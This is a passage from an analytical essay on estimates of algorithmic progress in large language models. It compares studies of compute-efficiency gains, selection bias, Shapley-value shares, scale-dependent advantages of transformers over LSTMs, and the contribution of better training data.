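Estimates based on the cost of running models are closer to a factor of 3 a year. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After restricting the data to open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026) pools their result with three estimates for training in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and gets a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

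*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) treats three estimates as independent and in close agreement: the threefold annual rate from Gundlach and colleagues, Epoch's eight-month halving time, and a figure of about 4 times a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the Gundlach figure is for running models, Epoch's is for pre-training them, and Amodei's is a guess.

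### Do better laboratories use more compute or less?

Ho and colleagues' 2024 equation implies that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is clearly false, and that the differences could bias the result. He adds a term ε for how far a laboratory is ahead of or behind the trend:

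$$D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y - Y_0) + \varepsilon}$$

This would do little harm if ε were unrelated to the amount of training data, but laboratories choose how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and underestimates progress. If they use less, it overestimates progress. Either is plausible, since a laboratory with skilled researchers may also be good at collecting data, or may be so far ahead that it doesn't need more.

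In Whitfill's simulations, the bias can be large in either direction. When effective data actually grows 1.6 times a year, the estimated growth is 1.2 times a year if the correlation between data and quality is 0.5, and 2.5 times if it is −0.5. He cautions that these numbers depend on how much he assumes laboratories differ.

Whitfill also gives a reason to suspect that the 2024 estimate is too high. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed, but Ho and colleagues estimate it at about 0.04. Since the exponential growth rate is β_year divided by β, their rate could be about nine times too high. If that factor applied to the whole estimate, the time for the compute needed to halve would lengthen from eight months to six years, and the yearly gain would fall from about 3 times to 1.1 times.

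Such a large correction is probably unwarranted. The experimental value describes how fast the reducible part of the loss falls, whereas Ho and colleagues mostly leave out the irreducible part, E, so their exponents describe the fall in the whole loss. If 80 per cent of the loss is irreducible, a 10 per cent fall in the rest lowers the total by only 2 per cent, so the exponent would be much smaller even without selection bias. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass and says the two values could differ for many other reasons.

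The broader objection still applies to nearly every estimate that relies on models developers happened to release. Ho, Denain and colleagues avoid part of the problem by measuring the value of compute within model families, but the yearly rise in b still depends on which models developers chose to train. Whitfill prefers experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random.

Ho accepts that the objection could be devastating for the 2024 estimate. He still thinks a gain of several times a year is likely, partly because of a comparison between two OpenAI models. GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Ho uses other GPT models' scores to estimate how much extra compute would have produced the same improvement, and gets a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

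Both models come from one developer, so differences between laboratories cannot explain the gap. But gpt-oss-20b can reason at length before it answers, and OpenAI may have trained it partly on the outputs of larger models, whose compute the comparison leaves out. Over the five years between the releases, a saving of 2 to 5 times a year compounds to roughly 40 to 4,000 times. Ho's guess of 10 times a year would compound to about 160,000 times if it held for the whole period, though he thinks progress may have sped up recently as post-training became more important.

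## How much of the growth comes from each source, and how uncertain is the total?

By Epoch's rates, physical compute accounts for a little over half of the growth in effective training compute. Because the two rates multiply, their shares come from their logarithms. If compute grows 4 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 3 times, compute's log share is

$$\frac{\ln 4}{\ln 4 + \ln 3} = 56\%$$

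Physical compute supplies between 56 and 59 per cent of the growth in effective compute, and algorithms supply the other 41 to 44 per cent. The higher figure for compute assumes that it grows 5 times a year. Ho and colleagues give compute a larger share, slightly under two-thirds, because their chart appears to use faster growth in physical compute, about 6.4 times a year.

### Shares of the improvement in performance

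Log shares divide up the growth in inputs, but an input can grow a lot without improving a model much. Ho and colleagues therefore also divide up the improvement in performance, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for splitting a joint result among its contributors. They measure performance by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

The benefit of one change depends on which others have already happened, so the method averages each change's benefit over every possible order. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 100. Scaling alone would lower it to 40, better algorithms alone to 70, and both together to 30. Scaling lowers perplexity by 60 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, an average of 50. Better algorithms lower it by 30 points if they come first and 10 if they come second, an average of 20. Scaling therefore accounts for 50 points of the 70-point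 improvement, or 71 per cent.

Ho and colleagues apply this to pairs of well-known models, using their fitted equation to predict the perplexities. Two rows from the conference version show how much the result depends on the pair chosen. The RNN in the first row is a recurrent neural network, an older design that reads text one word at a time.

| From → to | More parameters | More training text | Better use of text |
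|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) → GPT-3 | 50.2% | 26.0% | 24.4% |
| Transformer (2018) → GPT-3 | 63.1% | 29.7% | 7.4% |

The first two columns show the contribution of scaling, and the last shows that of algorithmic progress. Across all their pairs, Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to scaling and 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms. They say this is only weak evidence that compute mattered more, and that the table is illustrative.

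Algorithms account for less here than in the log shares, partly because doublings are not all equally useful. A log share counts a doubling of parameters and a doubling of effective data as the same amount of effective compute. But in the conference version's fit, doubling the parameters shrinks the parameter term of the loss by about 5.6 per cent, while doubling effective data shrinks the data term by only 2.1 per cent. Nearly all the algorithmic progress in that fit is in the use of data, so it counts for less per doubling.

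The other reason is that developers began spending far more on compute around 2018, so pairs that start with the 2018 transformer give algorithms a small share even though Ho and colleagues found no slowdown in algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used the same method for image recognition and found that algorithms and compute were about equally important.

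### How wide is the range for the total?

The ranges in this part are rough calculations from published intervals, not results that Epoch or anyone else has reported.

Take growth in compute as 5 times a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. For algorithms, take the preprint's halving time of 5 to 14 months, which is a gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year at 95% confidence. Assume that the errors are independent and that both rates are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The standard deviations of the logarithms are then about 0.12 and 0.27, and they combine as

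$$\sqrt{0.12^2 + 0.27^2} \approx 0.30$$

This gives growth in effective training compute of about 15 times a year, with a 90% range of roughly 9 to 25. More than four-fifths of the variance comes from the rate of algorithmic progress, so better data on compute would barely narrow the range.

The conference version's interval of 2 to 22 months is too lopsided for this calculation. Simply multiplying its two ends by 5 gives a range from about 7 to 320 times a year. The upper end is hard to believe. Later central estimates of the algorithmic rate also change the total a lot, and they reverse the order of the shares:

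| Algorithmic gain per year | Total, with compute at 5 times | Compute's log share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.46 (22-month halving) | 7 | 81% |
| 3 (Epoch's rounded rate) | 15 | 59% |
| 6 (benchmark estimate) | 30 | 47% |
| 10 (Anson Ho's guess) | 50 | 41% |
| 64 (2-month halving) | 320 | 28% |

The totals of 30 and 50 need particular care because they come from multiplying rates that describe different things. The compute growth rate is for the few largest models, while the algorithmic rates come from other sets of models and different measures of performance. Ho's guess also covers post-training.

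The errors in the compute and algorithmic estimates are also not fully independent. The benchmark method treats algorithmic progress as the improvement left after subtracting the effect of compute. If Epoch overestimates growth in compute, that method will underestimate progress in algorithms, and the errors will partly cancel. But the selection bias that Whitfill describes could push the algorithmic rate in either direction. Correlation between the errors has a small effect on the range compared with the choice of algorithmic rate. A correlation of 0.5 would widen the range from 9–25 to about 9–28, and a correlation of −0.5 would narrow it to about 10–23.

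Some improvements can also be counted in both rates. Steven Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. A company uses its chips at 60 per cent of their peak speed, buys more chips, and falls to 40 per cent because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then restore it to 60 per cent. The company might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who counts the operations performed has already included it in compute. Byrnes suspects that Dario Amodei's guess of 4 times a year includes a good deal of this. Ho and colleagues' estimate avoids it because they work from parameters and training text rather than cost or time.

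### Gains that grow with scale

Multiplying the rates also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) question this in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, where they separate innovations that help equally at every scale from those that help much more in large training runs.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the idea by comparing transformers with the LSTM (long short-term memory), a kind of recurrent network that was standard before 2017. They trained both at a range of small sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers, and fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute. The transformers' loss fell faster as compute grew, so their advantage over the LSTMs kept increasing.

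Ho reports in Epoch AI's newsletter that, in the first version of the study, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as a transformer at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as much at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. In a revision from November 2026, the gain is 7.9 times at the higher of two loss levels and 29 times at the lower.

Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer and reversed other individual improvements, such as a better way of encoding the position of each word. Most gave a gain of less than a factor of 2 that did not depend on scale. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for replacing the LSTM, predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain.

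The second innovation that depended on scale was a correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and training text. OpenAI researchers recommended in 2020 that most additional compute go into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules perform about the same for small models but that the correction produced a 3.7-fold efficiency gain by 2023. Ho and colleagues' conference version gives lower estimates of 1.25-fold for a model the size of GPT-2 and 1.6-fold for Google's much larger PaLM.

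Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of the 2023 frontier, Gundlach and colleagues get a total algorithmic gain of about 3,360 times since 2012:

- Replacing the LSTM with the transformer contributes 352 times.
- Dividing compute better between parameters and text contributes 3.7 times.
- Everything else contributes about 2.6 times.

The first two make up 88 per cent of the gain on a log scale. The total works out to 2.1 times a year, slightly less than the 2.23 in the first version. Gundlach and colleagues compare their total with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000 and attribute the remaining factor of 6.5 to data, other innovations and error. But the 22,000 covers only the nine years from 2014. If the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months over the full eleven years, the gain would be about 93,000, so the gap is closer to a factor of 28.

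### What this does to the shares

If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, some of what looks like algorithmic progress is a result of scaling. In the first version of the study, compute rose 30-fold between the two measurements while the advantage rose 4.1-fold. The advantage therefore grew as compute to the power s, where s is ln 4.1 / ln 30, or about 0.42. When compute grows fivefold in a year, the advantage grows by 5 to the power 0.42, or nearly 2 times, without anyone inventing anything. The growth rates of the logarithms then add up as

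$$g_{\text{eff}} = (1 + s)\,g_C + g_{\text{new}}$$

where g_C is the growth of physical compute and g_new is the growth from new methods at a fixed scale. With a total of 15 times a year, compute accounts for 9.8 and new methods for about 1.5. Compute's log share rises from 59 to 84 per cent.

The revised study gives a slightly lower slope. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage over the LSTM grows 63 per cent a year when compute grows 4.1 times a year, which makes s about 0.35 and compute's share 80 per cent. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organisation Forethought, uses the first version's numbers to compare a 21,400-fold algorithmic gain along the actual path of compute with a 155-fold gain if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Holding compute fixed removes half of the algorithmic progress on a log scale. Attributing half of a threefold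 yearly algorithmic gain to compute also gives compute a share of 80 per cent.

These shares are probably upper estimates, because they assume that Epoch's threefold rate includes all of the transformer's growing advantage. Ho and colleagues' equation has no term for an advantage that grows with scale. Compute and publication date rise together in their data, so that growth could appear in the fit as an effect of either one. When they estimated the transformer's gain directly, they assumed that the transformer lowers the loss by a fixed percentage, and found an 8.4-fold gain at 10²² FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues' 352-fold gain at a similar scale is about forty times as large.

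Both numbers are uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues ran their LSTMs at less than about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Over that range, the gain grows 56-fold if s is 0.35 and about 150-fold if s is a quarter larger. They also warn that better settings for the LSTM might have narrowed the gap, since few researchers have studied how to scale one. The general pattern is more reliable than the multiplier, because the two scale-dependent innovations still accounted for most of the log gain in their sensitivity tests.

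Dividing the growth differently between its sources leaves the past total at 15 times a year but changes the prediction for what would happen if compute stopped growing. Under Epoch's two separate rates, effective compute would still grow by a factor of 3 a year. With s between 0.35 and 0.42, it would grow by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.7 a year.

### Which older method is the comparison?

When gains depend on scale, the choice of reference method affects the growth rate of effective compute as well as its size. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. The efficiency of these models improves by 63 per cent a year relative to the LSTM, but stays at a factor of 2 relative to an ordinary transformer, which amounts to zero progress. That factor may not be constant,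 since Forethought cites two studies in which the benefit of a mixture of experts grows with compute.

Epoch AI encountered a version of this problem in image recognition. According to its paper *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress can differ about tenfold depending on whether researchers measure the compute needed to reach a low or a high level of accuracy. Early models might need almost unlimited compute to match the best current ones, so nearly all the progress at high accuracy appears to come from better algorithms.

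Byrnes concludes that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artifact of the method. He imagines that developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then only scale them up until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold in that time, he argues, Epoch's approach would count this as a tenfold algorithmic improvement, even though the algorithms did not change. He guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, add up to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30 per cent a year.

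The objection is much weaker when new methods are compared with recent ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare each new model with their own methods from a few months or a year before. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about 3 times. To remove the effect of scaling, it should use the 2026 methods to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 scale. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5 times, only a little lower.

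The bias is small because both years' methods already include the transformer, and only the newest innovations have had a chance to benefit from added compute. Davidson's argument therefore helps to defend rumours of tenfold annual gains inside companies, if the companies do measure progress this way. It doesn't apply to a rate estimated from eleven years of models, because those models span the change from LSTMs to transformers. Davidson asks companies to publish both calculations, which would show how large the bias is.

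### How much of the gain is better data?

Ho thinks better data, rather than better algorithms in the narrow sense, accounts for most recent software progress. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 (2024) would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2 (2019), yet the two models have fairly similar designs. He says the best argument for data comes from Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully processed and often AI-generated text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on it.

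In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the effects of newer training data and newer model recipes separately. They took a published recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. On a log scale, data supplied about two-thirds of the gain.

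Multiplying those factors would give 44. When Patel and Han changed both together, the gain was only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57 times a year, well below Epoch's threefold rate. They suggest that their models were too small to benefit from some innovations, and they did not test better tokenizers (the programs that break text into pieces), AI-generated text or material written by experts. They also think that filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text.

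Byrnes reaches a similar mix in a rough check of one case. The researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2 did seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this reduction might break down into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from running the hardware better and 8 from better data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed for training, by a combined factor of 40, or 1.7 a year. The four factors are guesses he chose to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

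Better data explains some progress that scale-dependent algorithms cannot. Ho points out that models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, so algorithms whose advantage grows with compute would have added little then. But some of the gain from data comes from compute that the totals leave out. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate Google's BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. This thirtyfold saving excludes the compute Google used to train BERT.
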